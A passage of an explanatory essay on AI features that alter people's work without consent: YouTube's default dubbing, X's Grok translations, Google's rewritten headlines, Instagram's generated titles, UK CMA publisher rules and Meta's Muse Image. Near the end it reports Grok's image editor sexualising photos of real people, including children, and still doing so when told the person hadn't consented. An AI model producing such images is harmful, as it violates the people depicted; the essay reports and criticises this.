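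A viewer who clicks on an English title knows he is choosing an English video, but YouTube also translates titles and descriptions, so a man in Hamburg who clicks on a German title may not realise that the video is in English. Translated titles bring in more people who need the dub, which makes dubbing by default easier to justify. But they also hide the original language, so viewers who don't need the dub can't take it into account when choosing.

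Translated titles can also be wrong. In July 2025 a Polish user posted a screenshot of a video called "Are There Any Non-Woke Operating Systems?" In YouTube's Polish version, the title became a question about whether any operating systems didn't need waking up. He couldn't find a way to see the original title. YouTube's support team replied that creators decide whether to add translated titles and that he could change his language setting. He answered that other videos would then appear in translation instead, a problem anyone who reads two languages would have.

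Unwelcome dubs are most likely on English videos, because many people learn English and YouTube dubs it into far more languages than it does any other. YouTube dubs most of the other languages it supports only into English. Americans who speak only English benefit greatly from this and rarely hear a dub of something they already understood. Most of the unwelcome dubs reach multilingual people elsewhere. PPC Land quotes one who thought that YouTube "as an American company doesn't understand multilingualism".

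The odds are different for a Japanese video in the United States, since most Americans don't know any Japanese. But the people who seek out Japanese videos include students of the language, fans who prefer the original voices, and Japanese people. Meta is now making a similar guess about posts on Threads, its text-based social network. In December 2026 it began testing a feature that shows Chinese, Japanese and Korean posts in English "for people in the US", as Hutchinson reports in *Threads tests automatic post translations* (2026). Millions of people in the US speak one of those languages at home, and they are surely more likely than their neighbours to follow accounts that post in it.

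### Watch history is a better guess

YouTube can judge which languages a person understands better from their watch history than from their location. Someone who has watched fifty lectures in English probably understands English, wherever they are. Migrants and travellers keep their watch history when they cross a border, and using a VPN doesn't change it.

Viewing history is also an incomplete guide to the languages a person understands. A new account has no history, and neither does a viewer who isn't signed in. A woman who reads Italian but has never watched an Italian video looks the same as someone who knows no Italian. An English-speaking father and a six-year-old who speaks only German may share an account on the family television, so no single guess suits both.

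A viewer's history can also reflect YouTube's earlier guesses. For example, YouTube might play the German dub of an English video first, and a viewer who is busy baking might leave it running. If YouTube records that he watched an English video, the record is fair evidence that he likes English-language videos. But if it records that he listened to German, its mistake becomes a reason to play him German dubs again. YouTube hasn't explained how it counts such cases.

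Buddhika Kottahachchi, who leads the dubbing product, has said that the system tries to play the original audio to people who understand it. That is the right aim, but PPC Land (2026) notes that the system sometimes guesses wrong. Viewers commenting on the podcast episode where he explained this complained that they were still getting dubbed versions of videos in languages they spoke.

### What YouTube has repaired

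The most useful fix lets viewers list the languages they prefer. YouTube had a setting for this by December 2025, according to TechPP (2025). If the original soundtrack is in a listed language, YouTube plays it. Google's *Watch videos in your preferred language* adds that the setting is separate from the viewer's location and app language, and that it applies to titles and descriptions as well as sound.

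Letting viewers list several languages also matters, because people who read more than one then don't have to choose which titles to see in a bad translation. A contributor to the forum thread *Everything is translated, help!* described how a reader of French and English faced that choice because YouTube accepted only one language.

The setting still doesn't let viewers turn dubbing off entirely. YouTube (2026) explained in May that videos in any other language "will be dubbed where possible", and in November Corbett confirmed in *Here's Why You Might Be Hearing AI Voice-Overs On YouTube* (2026) that there was still no full opt-out. This doesn't accommodate people who like to hear a language they don't understand, perhaps with subtitles, because they are learning it or want the speaker's real voice. They shouldn't have to claim to know every language YouTube dubs from in order to avoid dubbing.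 If they made that claim, assuming the menu allows it, they would lose the translated titles that help them find such videos.

The setting helps only people who find it. A viewer has to realise that a dub is playing, suspect that YouTube has a setting for it, and look under "Languages" in the phone app or "Playback" on the web. YouTube could help everyone else by asking a question the first time it is about to dub a video, such as "This video is in English. Do you understand English?" Instagram partly addresses the problem by dubbing into the language a viewer has set, according to TechNews' *創作者福音！Instagram Reels 自動翻譯再升級，支援日文等翻譯配音＋完美對嘴* (2026).

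YouTube has also improved the dubs. heise online described the early voices as tinny and robotic, and sometimes sped up to 1.5 times the original pace. In its 2025 guidance, YouTube acknowledged that dubs didn't carry over the speaker's tone and emotion. Expressive speech, which YouTube launched for all channels in eight languages, is meant to fix that.

A more natural voice makes an unwanted dub less unpleasant but harder to notice. No viewer in Germany could have mistaken the early robotic voice for an American cook's. Corbett's article is about people who hear AI voices on YouTube without realising it, and lip syncing would remove another clue. YouTube labels these videos "auto-dubbed", but the label is in the description, which many people never open. Unless YouTube makes the label more prominent as the voices improve, fewer of the people who want the original will know that they aren't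 hearing it.

YouTube added filters that recognise videos it shouldn't dub, such as music and silent vlogs. These filters examine the video, so they don't affect YouTube's guess about the viewer's language.

### What the usage figures can't tell us

YouTube's main evidence that people like dubbing is that more than 6 million viewers a day watched at least ten minutes of automatically dubbed video in December 2025. The ten-minute minimum excludes people who immediately switched away from the dub, so many of those counted must have found it useful, or at least bearable.

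But the figure combines people who needed the dub with people who got it by default and let it play. Some of the second group didn't notice, some didn't know how to switch, and some noticed but didn't bother. We can't tell from the total how large each group is. Six million is also a small part of YouTube's audience, but that isn't evidence against dubbing, since most people mostly watch videos in languages they know.

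An earlier figure sounds more like a measure of preference. In February 2025 YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, wrote that viewers "choosing" a dub accounted for over 40% of watch time where one was available. If a viewer who never touched the menu counts as choosing, this figure has the same weakness. Rijo, who reports Mohan's figure, adds that all the adoption figures come from YouTube and that nobody has audited them.

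Kottahachchi's third figure is that people watch the dubbed version of a video for about 75% as long as others watch the original, or 7.5 minutes on average if the original averages 10. He takes this as good news because those viewers previously had no access to the video. The dub would be a success for everyone if each viewer watched for about 7.5 minutes, but the average would be the same if three quarters watched for the full 10 and the rest, who spoke English well, left as soon as they heard the dub.

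YouTube could quite easily test how many viewers want the dub. It could pick viewers at random, play the original first for half of them with a clear button for the dub, and play the dub first for the other half with an equally clear button for the original. Suppose 30% of the first group ended up listening to the dub, and 80% of the second. The default would have caused the gap of 50 percentage points, and YouTube would know that only about three in ten viewers wanted the dub enough to press a button. heise online mentions that YouTube once asked users how they liked the feature, so YouTube may already have better evidence than it has published.

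### The case for dubbing by default

People who know only one language can't use most of what is on YouTube if few videos are in that language. Subtitles help many of them, but not small children, people who read with difficulty, blind people, or anyone who can't look at the screen, for example while cooking. Human dubbing would serve them better, but few creators can pay for it. The founders of Aloud, the Google project that grew into YouTube's dubbing feature, wrote in 2022 that dubbing used to take weeks and a large budget.

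Good evidence suggests that people want translated audio when the quality is high. In a two-year pilot using tracks recorded by human speakers, more than a quarter of watch time came from languages other than the video's main one, and the chef Jamie Oliver's channel tripled its views. These results may not hold for synthetic voices.

Users have sometimes welcomed text translation too. He (2026), in *Machine Translation in the Wild*, analysed 6,723 comments about the translation feature that the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu launched in January 2025. The comments were generally positive, with some concerns about accuracy. However, they were replies to the company's own posts promoting the feature, which probably attracted enthusiasts, so users overall may have been less favourable.

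The strongest argument for dubbing by default is that a viewer who doesn't understand the original loses the whole video without a dub, while a viewer who does understand it loses only a few seconds switching tracks. The calculation above already allows for this by counting an unwanted dub as only a quarter as bad as a welcome one is good, and asking still scores higher. The argument is much stronger for a language that hardly any of a video's viewers know. If 90 in 100 need the dub, playing it to everyone scores 90 − 10 × 0.25 = 87.5, against 80 for asking each time, so YouTube might as well dub by default. On these numbers, it can't justify doing the same for English in Germany.

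### X's translations and the readers nobody wrote for

X, formerly Twitter, used to put a "Translate post" button under posts in foreign languages. In late March 2026 it began translating them automatically with xAI's Grok model, and on 7 April it extended this to users worldwide, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). Nikita Bier, X's head of product, called it the largest cultural exchange in history.

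X translates posts into the reader's preferred language, according to Outlook Business' *X Launches Auto Post Translation Feature*. This is a better signal than an IP address, because a German on holiday in Japan should still see German. But it doesn't show which posts the reader could have understood without translation, since someone whose app is in German may also read English and Turkish.

Social Media Today reported that Bier told users they could turn translation off by tapping a gear icon, but this works for only one language at a time. PiunikaWeb (2026) found no way to turn off translation for all languages at once, and could not confirm a user's suggestion that listing the languages you know in the settings would help. This is a small chore for someone who reads three languages, but someone who wants every post in the original has to repeat it each time a new language appears.

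In Japan, many of the objections came from people who write rather than from readers. Yuu Kamiya, a novelist who speaks Japanese and Portuguese, complained in July 2026 that X's translations paraphrase freely and display things that nobody wrote. Unseen Japan's *Japanese Social Media Auto-Translation*, which reports his post, gives an example in which the software replaced a visual novel's title with that of an unrelated anime series. Japanese sentences often leave out the subject, so the software has to guess who did what in a post that reads "Finally did it". Holwerda (2026), in *Twitter’s “AI” translate feature is deep into hardcore pornography*, describes more serious mistakes, in which harmless posts were translated into obscene ones.

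When translation is automatic, a reader who no longer has to press a button for it may take the machine's words for the writer's own. The writer, who sees only his Japanese text, won't understand why strangers are angry with him. Rhett Shull feared much the same harm when YouTube smoothed his face, in which the audience blames the person whose name is on the post.

Better software would reduce that harm, but even a perfect translation would reach people the writer hadn't been addressing. One user quoted in Asia Business Daily's *Rebuilding the Tower of Babel", "The Largest Cultural Exchange Ever* said it was like waking up to find an Italian man and an Indonesian woman going through the fridge. More seriously, Kanon Aoki, a YouTuber and former television presenter, argues that translation exposes a global audience to hostile posts by a small, loud minority, and that this audience may then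 conclude that all Japanese people think that way.

In October 2026, Japanese and French-speaking users spent days insulting each other on X. The quarrel began with Japanese posts about unrest in France, some of which used unrelated footage and a fabricated picture of an elderly couple being robbed. It moved on to jokes about the German defeat of France in 1940 and the bombing of Hiroshima. Allen (2026), in *Why French and Japanese X Users Declared War On Each Other*, partly blames automatic translation, because it brought the posts to people who might never have come across them. Partial blame seems right. The false images and the racism didn't come from Grok, and a determined reader could have found the same insults using X's old translate button, but most people wouldn't have used it to check whether strangers were insulting them.

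The same unrequested exposure can be delightful. In March a Japanese manga artist posted a drawing of American soldiers getting excited about bacon at a barbecue restaurant. The translated post drew about 24 million views, and former US service members replied with memories of their own.

By translating posts for everybody, X changed their likely audience without asking the writers. People phrase things for the readers they expect, and a joke among Japanese football fans relies on readers who know the players and the tone. The posts were already public, and a person who publishes something has no right to keep it from foreigners. That is a good reason not to let writers veto a translation that a reader requests, but it is a weaker defence of translating every post for everybody.

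The reader's switch doesn't let writers control whether their posts are translated. A woman in Lyon who turns off translation from Japanese will see Japanese text again, but a writer in Osaka can't make that choice for her. Even if he changes his own settings, his posts will still appear in French to readers there who haven't changed theirs. He could restrict his account to approved followers, but that would also shut out strangers in Japan. If a post has already started a quarrel, he can delete it, but screenshots will still circulate. X could let writers bring back the old translate button under their posts, so that foreign readers could still get a translation on request.

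## Google's rewritten headlines and Instagram's generated titles

Most people who see a news story on Google read only the headline, so rewriting it changes everything they learn from the story. In December 2025, Google was testing AI-written headlines on publishers' stories, and Instagram turned out to be giving users' posts AI-written titles that appeared only in search results. As with YouTube's translated titles, these features left the work itself unchanged but altered the words by which people find and judge it.

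### From a small test to a feature

Google Discover is a feed of stories that Google picks for each user of its smartphone app. In December, Google described the AI-written headlines there as "a small UI [user interface] experiment for a subset of Discover users." By January, it was calling them a feature and saying they did well on user satisfaction, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Tested AI Headlines In Discover. Now It's Testing Them In Search*.

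In March 2026 The Verge, a technology news site, reported that Google was also changing headlines in ordinary search results, where several of its staff had found their articles under titles they hadn't written. Google confirmed a "small and narrow" test, which also affected sites other than news, and said it hadn't approved a wider launch. Search Engine Journal noted that Google had described its Discover test in much the same way a month before making it a feature. *The Identity Crisis Coming for News SEO* (2026), an article in the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR), reported that Google said in April it had no plans to roll out the Search version but would run similar experiments in future. Publishers have since gained a setting that keeps their articles out of some of Google's AI features, though it probably doesn't affect headlines.

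Publishers depend heavily on Google Discover and Search. An analysis of more than 400 publishers found that Discover's share of their visits from Google had risen from 37% to about 68%, and much of the rest comes from Search.

Publishers also have trouble finding out that Google has rewritten a headline. None of the new titles in Search carried a notice, and Google offers no tool that lists them, so editors have to search for their own stories and compare the headlines. Even then they may miss a change, because the test was meant to match titles to search queries. An editor who searches with different words from her readers might see her original headline and conclude that Google hasn't rewritten it.

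Google hasn't explained how it measured user satisfaction. If it asked readers or counted their taps, a false headline could score well, because readers who believe it have no reason to complain.

### How a title can match a search and lose the story

Google told The Verge that it wanted to match titles better to users' queries. One of The Verge's headlines began "I used the 'cheat on everything' AI tool" and went on to say that the tool hadn't helped the writer cheat on anything. Google shortened the headline in its results to "'Cheat on everything' AI tool".

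A headline like that names a subject and then makes a claim about it. People who search usually know the subject and hope to learn the claim, so their queries tend to contain only the first half of the headline.

A crude way to score a title is to take the share of its words that also occur in the query. Suppose someone searches for "cheat on everything AI tool". The Verge's full headline scores 44%, because 7 of its 16 words are in the query. Google's version scores 100%, because all 5 of its words are. Google hasn't published its method, which is surely more sophisticated, but any system that rewards a close match will tend to cut words that aren't in the query. Here, those words gave the reviewer's verdict on the tool, and without them a reader could take the title for a product page or even a recommendation.

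Google replaced The Verge's headline "Microsoft is rebranding Copilot in the most Microsoft way possible" with "Copilot Changes: Marketing Teams at it Again". The new headline omits Microsoft and the rebranding, so readers might think the product had changed. It also adds a sneer at marketing teams, which readers will attribute to The Verge.

Discover's worst known mistake had a different cause, since people don't type a query to get a feed. According to CJR, Google put the headline "US reverses foreign drone ban" on an article in the technology magazine PCMag that reported the opposite. An article explaining that a ban still stands will share most of its vocabulary with one announcing that the ban is over, so software that shortens it to five words can identify the right subject and still reverse the meaning with one wrong verb.

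### How good Google's defence is

Google's best defence is that it has rewritten titles for years. One analysis of over 80,000 page titles found that it had changed 61% of them, and a follow-up found 76%. Many web pages have useless titles such as "Home", and few of their owners would object to a better one. But the older system follows rules to pick from text that somebody has already written about the page, such as its main heading or the wording of links to it.

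Google told CJR that the Copilot title also came from the page, because a language model had generated it from text in the article. Search Engine Journal reports that the article never used that phrase. Both statements can be true if Google meant that the model composed a new title based on the article. In that case, Google's defence doesn't address the quality of the title, since the false headline about drones could also have come from text on the page.

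Google said the test was small but gave no figures, so that point is harder to assess. Google runs tens of thousands of experiments on live traffic every year, and publishers couldn't sensibly approve each one, but most of them don't show a rewritten headline with the publisher's name.

Google says the AI-written lines in Discover are titles for "trending topics", not headlines for particular articles. CJR replies that they look like headlines and often link to just one story. "US reverses foreign drone ban" also fails as a topic label because it makes a claim, which was false. If Google wants labels, it could leave out the verbs and write "Foreign drone ban", which only names the topic.

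Sean Hollister, a senior editor at The Verge, compared Google to a bookshop that tears the covers off the books on display and retitles them. The comparison fits the Search test, except that a rewritten headline is probably harder to notice than a missing cover.

### Instagram's titles for posts that had none

Many Instagram posts have no title. 404 Media's *Instagram Is Generating Inaccurate SEO Bait for Your Posts* revealed that the app was writing titles itself, seemingly as search engine optimisation (SEO), to help posts rank higher on Google. Instagram puts these titles and longer descriptions in the code of each post's web page, where search engines read them. People using the app don't see them, so creators would normally have to find their own posts on Google to discover what Instagram had written.

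The novelist Jeff VanderMeer posted an untitled video of a rabbit eating a banana. According to Engadget's *Instagram is generating SEO-bait headlines for its users' posts*, it appeared in search results as "Meet the Bunny Who Loves Eating Bananas, A Nutritious Snack For Your Pet". The title turned his video into feeding advice under his name. A Massachusetts library's post promoting a reading of one of his books was given a title inviting people to join him on "a Thrilling Beachside Adventure".

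Sam Chapman of Engadget posted about Bloomhunter, a board game he created. Instagram's description called it Floramino, a puzzle game on the online store Steam, and added that "the demo looks fun". Anyone who believed the description would have thought Chapman was recommending a different game.

Brian Dang, a cosplayer, objected to mediocre text that describes people in ways they wouldn't describe themselves. His objection would still apply if every title were accurate, because a cosplayer's public image is much of what he offers.

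Google could also display titles that Instagram generated, because the title in a page's code is one of the sources it uses when choosing what to display. If Google used Instagram's invented title for the rabbit video, it could truthfully say that it had taken the words from the page.

Instagram's owner, Meta, told Engadget that the titles help people understand what others have shared, but that the titles "may not always be 100% accurate". Engadget found no way to refuse only the titles. Users could stop search engines from listing their posts, but this appeared to remove the posts from search altogether.

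When refusing a generated title means disappearing from search results, people who don't refuse haven't necessarily agreed. Suppose a game designer values being found through search at 10, and a bad title takes away 2. He will stay in search because he is still 8 ahead, and he would stay even if the title took away 9. To Meta, he looks the same as someone who is happy with his title. Consent is supposed to be specific, but this setting combines the choice to appear in search with the choice to accept a generated title. Meta could separate them by adding a box for the creator's own title, so it wouldn't have to guess what a video is about.

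### What publishers can refuse under the UK rule

Website owners used to face a similar choice with Google. They could add a tag called nosnippet to keep a page's text out of AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in Google's results. But the tag also removed the ordinary preview under the page's link, as Search Engine Journal's *What Opting Out Of Google’s AI Search Features Means Now* explains.

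The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has ordered Google to separate the two. In October 2025 it designated Google as having "strategic market status" in search, which allows it to set rules for the company's conduct, and it imposed the first of these on 3 June 2026. The CMA's *Notice under Section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* defines a publisher as anyone who makes content available on the web. Publishers can withhold their content from training, in which Google uses text to build or adjust its AI models, and from grounding, in which a model uses the text to write or check a particular answer. This applies to AI features in search and to other products such as the Gemini assistant. The rule protects publishers worldwide, but only covers what Google shows to people in the UK.

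The new setting is an opt-out, and Google's help page for it, *Search generative AI control*, confirms that every site starts out included. Some publishers asked the CMA to make Google get explicit agreement first, and some argued that they had let Google copy their pages only so that it could display and link to them in search results. In its decision, *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), the CMA replied that the government was dealing with copyright separately, and it didn't change the default.

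Google is not allowed to penalise publishers who refuse, for example by moving them down the ordinary results. The CMA's *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Publisher Conduct Requirement* add that Google should keep showing previews of these publishers' pages, and shouldn't change how it presents the pages in order to reduce clicks. The ban is aimed at deliberate punishment, and the CMA accepts that Google may not be able to prevent every indirect effect on its rankings.

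The notes also let Google negotiate with a publisher over whether the publisher will use the controls. Tobitt (2026), in *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out of Google*, reported in July that new Google deals stop publishers from opting out. The CMA expects publishers to bargain from a stronger position because they have the right to refuse, so a publisher that gives up that right in return for good terms has used it as intended. Small publishers may not get good terms, however.

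### Why the rule probably doesn't cover headlines

The CMA's notice applies to search features that depend on generative AI, "such as AI Overviews and AI Mode" (AI Mode answers questions in a conversation). Neither the notice nor its notes mention headlines or titles, but a title that a language model writes from an article fits the notice's definition reasonably well.

In its notes, however, the CMA expects Google's controls to cover services that "produce a substantial amount of generative output" in response to users' queries. A seven-word title is hardly substantial, and Discover shows headlines to people who haven't entered a query. So publishers probably can't use the rule to refuse rewritten headlines. They could still argue that the broader wording of the notice lets them, and the CMA can revise its notes as products change.

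Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* announced the setting in June and gave AI Overviews, AI Mode and AI Overviews in Discover as examples of what it covers. Google also told The Verge that any wider launch of rewritten titles in Search might not use generative AI. If it didn't, the rule wouldn't apply to those titles, however misleading they were. As in the dispute over YouTube's Shorts, a definition based on the type of software doesn't address the creators' complaint.

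The ban on penalties gives publishers a little protection. Google couldn't give a site worse headlines for opting out of its AI features, but it could still rewrite the headlines of all sites, whether or not they had opted out.

The CMA also requires Google to take reasonable steps to attribute publishers' content clearly and accurately. Putting a false claim above PCMag's name looks like inaccurate attribution, but the duty covers only the same AI features. Even where it applies, publishers have no special procedure for demanding a correction. Some asked for one, but the CMA decided it would be too burdensome because Google's index contains several billion websites. It suggested that publishers with continuing concerns could withdraw the affected content.

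Withdrawing consent works too slowly for news. Google says a change to the setting generally takes a few days to apply, and by then most people who will ever see a false headline on a breaking story will already have seen it.

### Whether Google met the first deadline

Most of the rule took effect on 3 December 2026, but Google has until 3 March 2027 to let publishers withhold individual pages from AI answers in search. Google had argued that a page-by-page control would be costly and could confuse users, but later told the CMA that it could build one in nine months.

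Google seems to have met most of the requirements due in December. It began testing the main setting in June and had made it available to site owners worldwide by 1 September, according to *Google Search Console Generative AI Performance Report & AI Control Live* (Schwartz, 2026). Owners can apply it to a whole site or to one folder, which the rule requires at this stage. For training, Google directs them to an older control called Google-Extended.

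To decide whether to leave, publishers need to know how many visits Google's AI features send them, but for months Google's reports showed only how often their links had appeared. Google began adding clicks and click-through rates (the share of appearances that lead to a click) on 1 December, two days before the deadline, according to *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data* (Schwartz, 2026).

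The CMA also expects publishers to be able to identify these visits in their own records, so they can see whether the visitors stay, subscribe or buy anything. Totals in Google's dashboard wouldn't be enough for that. A firmer verdict will have to wait until the CMA has reviewed the reports that Google must file every six months in the first year.

### What opting out costs

A site that opts out gets no links or visits from the AI features. Google says that among sites whose links appear in these features every day, half get a higher click-through rate there than from Search overall. This figure doesn't measure how many more people would have clicked on an ordinary result if no AI answer had appeared above it.

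Publishers who opt out may also lose traffic from non-AI features such as Top Stories, a row of news articles that has long been part of Google's results. NewzDash, which sells tracking data to publishers, found that Google sometimes places this row inside an AI Overview. Among the trending news results it tracked that had a Top Stories row, the row was inside an AI Overview in 15.5% of cases in the United States and 17.46% in the UK. NewzDash hasn't published its sample sizes. Its founder, John Shehata, expects publishers who opt out to disappear from the rows inside AI Overviews, but Search Engine Journal notes that Google hasn't confirmed this.

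The costs of refusing differ a good deal from case to case:

| What the person wants to refuse | How they can refuse it | What else they lose |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram's generated titles | Turn off search indexing | Being found through search engines |
| Google's AI answers, before June 2026 | Add the nosnippet tag | Ordinary previews in search results |
| Google's AI answers, now | Exclude the site or folder in Google's settings | Links and visits from AI features, and perhaps some Top Stories places |
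| Google's rewritten search titles | Remove the page from Google Search | All visits from Google Search |

Competition between publishers makes refusing harder. Suppose ten newspapers report the same court ruling, and Google's AI Overview draws on all of them. If one opts out, Google can write nearly the same summary from the other nine. That paper loses its link in the summary, and readers who are content with the summary still won't visit it. If all ten opted out, Google couldn't summarise their reports, and readers would have to open one. Each paper may therefore be better off staying, even if all ten would gain by leaving together.

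Some respondents told the CMA that publishers may feel unable to opt out because AI Overviews are so prominent. Spencer Cohen and Todd Davies, who study competition law, argue that an opt-out would neither protect publishers' businesses nor give them a meaningful choice. The CMA thinks the opt-out will help with the imbalance of power between Google and publishers, and has promised further measures if it doesn't. Page-level control should make opting out less damaging, because a newspaper could withhold an expensive investigation and leave its weather page in, although Google could still use rival publishers' summaries of the investigation.

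### Why fixing a headline doesn't fix what people believe

Google can replace a false headline in seconds. The change is easy to undo by the measure used for photographs and soundtracks, because the article itself was never altered. The harm is that people who have already scrolled past remember the false headline.

Suppose Discover shows 100,000 people a false headline in the morning saying that the United States lifted a ban. The 5,000 who open the article have a chance to find out that the headline is wrong. If Google corrects it at noon and a tenth of the other 95,000 see the new version, 85,500 people will still believe the false claim because they have seen neither the article nor the correction.

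Newspapers usually correct their mistakes by adding a note to the article, but PCMag's article was accurate. A note about Google's headline would have reached only people who opened the article, where they could already read the true story.

Even people who see a correction may keep relying on the false information. In an experiment published in 1994 by the psychologists Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert, people read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. An early message mentioned oil paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said the closet had been empty. Most readers remembered the correction, but many still drew on the paint and gas when they answered questions about the fire. The false detail had explained what happened, and the correction offered no other explanation. A short news headline may be easier to correct, since "the ban still stands" is a complete alternative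 to "the ban is over", but the reader has to see the correction.

Google is better placed than a newspaper to repair this kind of damage. A newspaper can't tell who saw its front page, but Discover is a personal feed, so Google should be able to identify the users it showed a false headline. It could put a correction at the top of their feeds the next time they open the app. It couldn't do this for people who saw a false title in Search without signing in.

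## Instagram and X features that let strangers alter people's photos

In July 2026 Meta began letting users put people from someone else's public Instagram photos into AI-generated pictures. YouTube and Google had altered other people's work themselves, but here a stranger requested each picture. Meta treated every adult with a public account as having agreed to this. X had made a similar choice with its Grok image editor in December 2025, and users sexualised photos of women and children with it on a huge scale.

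### Muse Image, day by day

Meta launched Muse Image, the first image generator from its Superintelligence Labs, on 7 July. A user could type @ and the name of a public Instagram account, and the tool would draw on that account's photos. Meta's *Introducing Muse Image and Muse Video* (2026) says the model can combine people, clothing, objects and surroundings from several reference pictures. A user could therefore make an image of one stranger wearing a second stranger's jacket on a beach from a third stranger's photo.

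Meta turned the feature on at launch for all accounts except private ones and those of people under 18. In its launch announcement, which Marketing Edge reposted in its original form, Meta promised "an easy setting to turn this feature off at any time" but didn't say outright that the feature was already on.

On 8 July technology sites told readers where to find the setting, which was a pair of switches under "Sharing and reuse". One was for reels and the other was for posts, including the profile photo, according to Android Authority's *Got a public Instagram account?* (2026). Instagram's help page said that people would not be notified when someone used their content with Meta's AI features. Some people couldn't refuse yet because Meta was still rolling out the switches, according to MacRumors' *Meta's New AI Image Tool Can Use Your Public Instagram Photos* (2026). Others complained that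 a switch they had turned off came back on, according to Kanchwala's *Instagram Users Raise Privacy Concerns Over Meta’s AI Image Tool*.

Reports also differed on whether the switches protected old photos. Fstoppers' *Meta Just Made Your Public Instagram Photos Fair Game for AI* quotes a support page saying that changes "only apply to future media", which would have left years of earlier photos available. But MacRumors' *Stop Others Using Your Instagram Photos in AI Prompts* says that with both switches off, nobody could tag a user's photos into AI creations. Neither turning off the switches nor making the account private deleted images people had already generated.

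On 9 July the actors' union SAG-AFTRA urged its members, and everyone else on Instagram, to opt out of the feature. It called anything other than "a clear and conspicuous OPT-IN" unacceptable, according to Kotzer (2026) in *Meta Removes Latest AI Integration On Instagram Following SAG-AFTRA Backlash*. The talent agency CAA asked Meta to "make protection the default", according to Tubefilter (2026), and the consumer group Public Citizen called the feature an "egregious invasion" of privacy.

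Meta was still defending the feature on 10 July. Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026) quotes Alexandr Wang, who runs the lab that built it, saying the company was "being thoughtful about what the next steps for that product should be". At 3:45 p.m. Pacific time that day, less than 77 hours after the announcement, Meta added a note to its launch post, *Introducing Muse Image* (2026), saying the feature had "missed the mark" and was no longer available.

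YouTube had taken 54 days to confirm that it was retouching Shorts. Meta's feature was much easier to object to, because Meta announced it publicly and people could photograph and share the setting. The feature also threatened actors, who earn their living from their faces. They have a union and agents to speak for them, and a less famous group might have waited longer for a response.

Meta withdrew only a very convenient way to alter other people's photos. It kept the rest of Muse Image, so users can still upload a picture they have saved, including one of somebody else, and ask for changes.

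Meta also said it would bring the model to its advertising tools within weeks. It has had trouble with default settings in those tools before. PPC Land reports that in June the outdoor retailer REI discovered Meta had enrolled it in a different AI image tool without its knowledge. The tool had deformed a bicycle in an REI advert, which ran on Instagram for about a week before anyone at REI noticed.

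### Whether Meta was training on the photos

Some reports said the July feature trained Meta's AI on people's posts. One example is Kaspersky's headline, *Meta briefly let its AI train on Instagram posts… before backpedaling*. *Meta's Muse image rollout shows why transparency matters in AI* (2026), by the law firm CMS, also described the concern as one about training.

In training, a company runs a vast collection of pictures through a model and adjusts the numbers inside it, so each picture slightly influences everything the model later produces. But in generation, the trained model receives a photo along with a prompt and uses the photo only for that request.

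Meta's statements show that the July setting concerned image generation. Meta described @-mentioning an account as "one way for people to generate images", and the switches controlled whether others could "create with and reuse" someone's content. Kaspersky's article also describes image generation, although its headline suggests otherwise.

But Meta does train on public photos, and it was doing so years earlier. Meta's *Privacy Matters* (2023) says that public Instagram and Facebook posts, including photos, helped train the models behind the AI features the company launched that year. Meta's account of its training data also lists public content from its products as a source. So people who suspected Meta of training on their photos were right, but the new switches gave them no way to stop it, and withdrawing the @-mention feature didn't stop it either.

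### Viewing a photo, reusing it and depicting the person in it

Suppose the woman who photographed her father's seventieth birthday has a public account. During those three days in July, a stranger could have tagged her and asked for her father as a cartoon pirate. That would have taken three kinds of permission:

- **Viewing.** She allowed strangers to see the photo when she made her account public.
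- **Reuse.** The stranger's picture borrows from hers. She took the photo, so she normally owns the copyright and can agree to this.
- **Depiction.** The new picture shows her father as something he never was, and owning the copyright doesn't entitle her to agree to that for him.

Instagram had a separate control for viewing, but its "Sharing and reuse" switches covered both AI image generation and older features such as remixes, templates and stickers. A dancer who wanted people to remix her reels to help her dance spread would also have to let strangers generate pictures of her.

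The father couldn't opt out himself, because the setting belonged to his daughter's account. Children who appeared in adults' public posts had the same problem. Meta excluded a 15-year-old's own account but didn't explain what would happen to a child in an adult's post, according to eWeek's *Meta’s Muse Image Faces Backlash Over Instagram Consent*. Fstoppers makes a similar point about the clients pictured in professional photographers' public portfolios.

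These permissions were legally separate long before AI. A 1907 German law generally requires the consent of the person shown before anyone publishes a portrait, no matter who took it, with exceptions for matters such as news. Germany passed the law partly because of a scandal in 1898, when two photographers broke into Otto von Bismarck's house and took pictures of his corpse.

Apps can also require a person's permission before others depict them. OpenAI's video app Sora, launched in September 2025, had people record themselves before others could put them in videos through its "cameo" feature. They chose who could use their likeness and could remove videos that included it. Meta could do much the same for still pictures by letting adults opt in by providing a few photos of themselves.

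Honouring the wishes of everyone who appears in a public photo would be harder, because Instagram would have to recognise their faces to find out whether they had agreed. Many people would dislike a database of faces even more than having their photos altered. Using only pictures that people have offered of themselves avoids the problem.

### Grok's image editor on X

In late December 2025, X added a button that let users edit pictures in other people's posts with Grok. The Verge reported that users didn't need the poster's permission and that X didn't tell the poster about the edit. Users could also tag Grok in a reply, and it would publish the altered picture underneath the original. Within days, many users were using Grok to undress or otherwise sexualise real people in pictures, including children.

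The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok produced over eleven days. It estimated that around 3 million were sexualised, about 190 a minute, and that around 23,000 of those appeared to show children. These figures cover all of Grok's images on X, including any that didn't start from a photo, so they don't measure how many real people were harmed. Even if only one in a hundred of the sexualised images was an edited photo of a real person, there would be 30,000 such images.

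X restricted the tool in stages. On 9 January 2026 it limited image requests in replies to paying subscribers, but other users could still use the editor through the button and Grok's separate app. Requiring payment may make abusers easier to trace, but it doesn't ensure that the woman in the photo has consented.

On 14 January X said it had stopped the Grok account from editing real people into revealing clothing, including for subscribers. It also promised to stop users from generating such pictures where they were illegal. Reuters journalists later tested Grok on photos of themselves and one another, and it still produced sexualised versions in many cases, even when they told it the person hadn't consented.

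Governments reacted quickly. India demanded action from X in early January, and Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. On 12 January, Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened a formal investigation of X under the Online Safety Act, which allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue. On 26 January, the European Commission opened proceedings under the Digital Services Act to examine whether X had properly assessed the risks of Grok's features before deploying them. Fstoppers notes that Ofcom was still investigating when Muse Image appeared in July.

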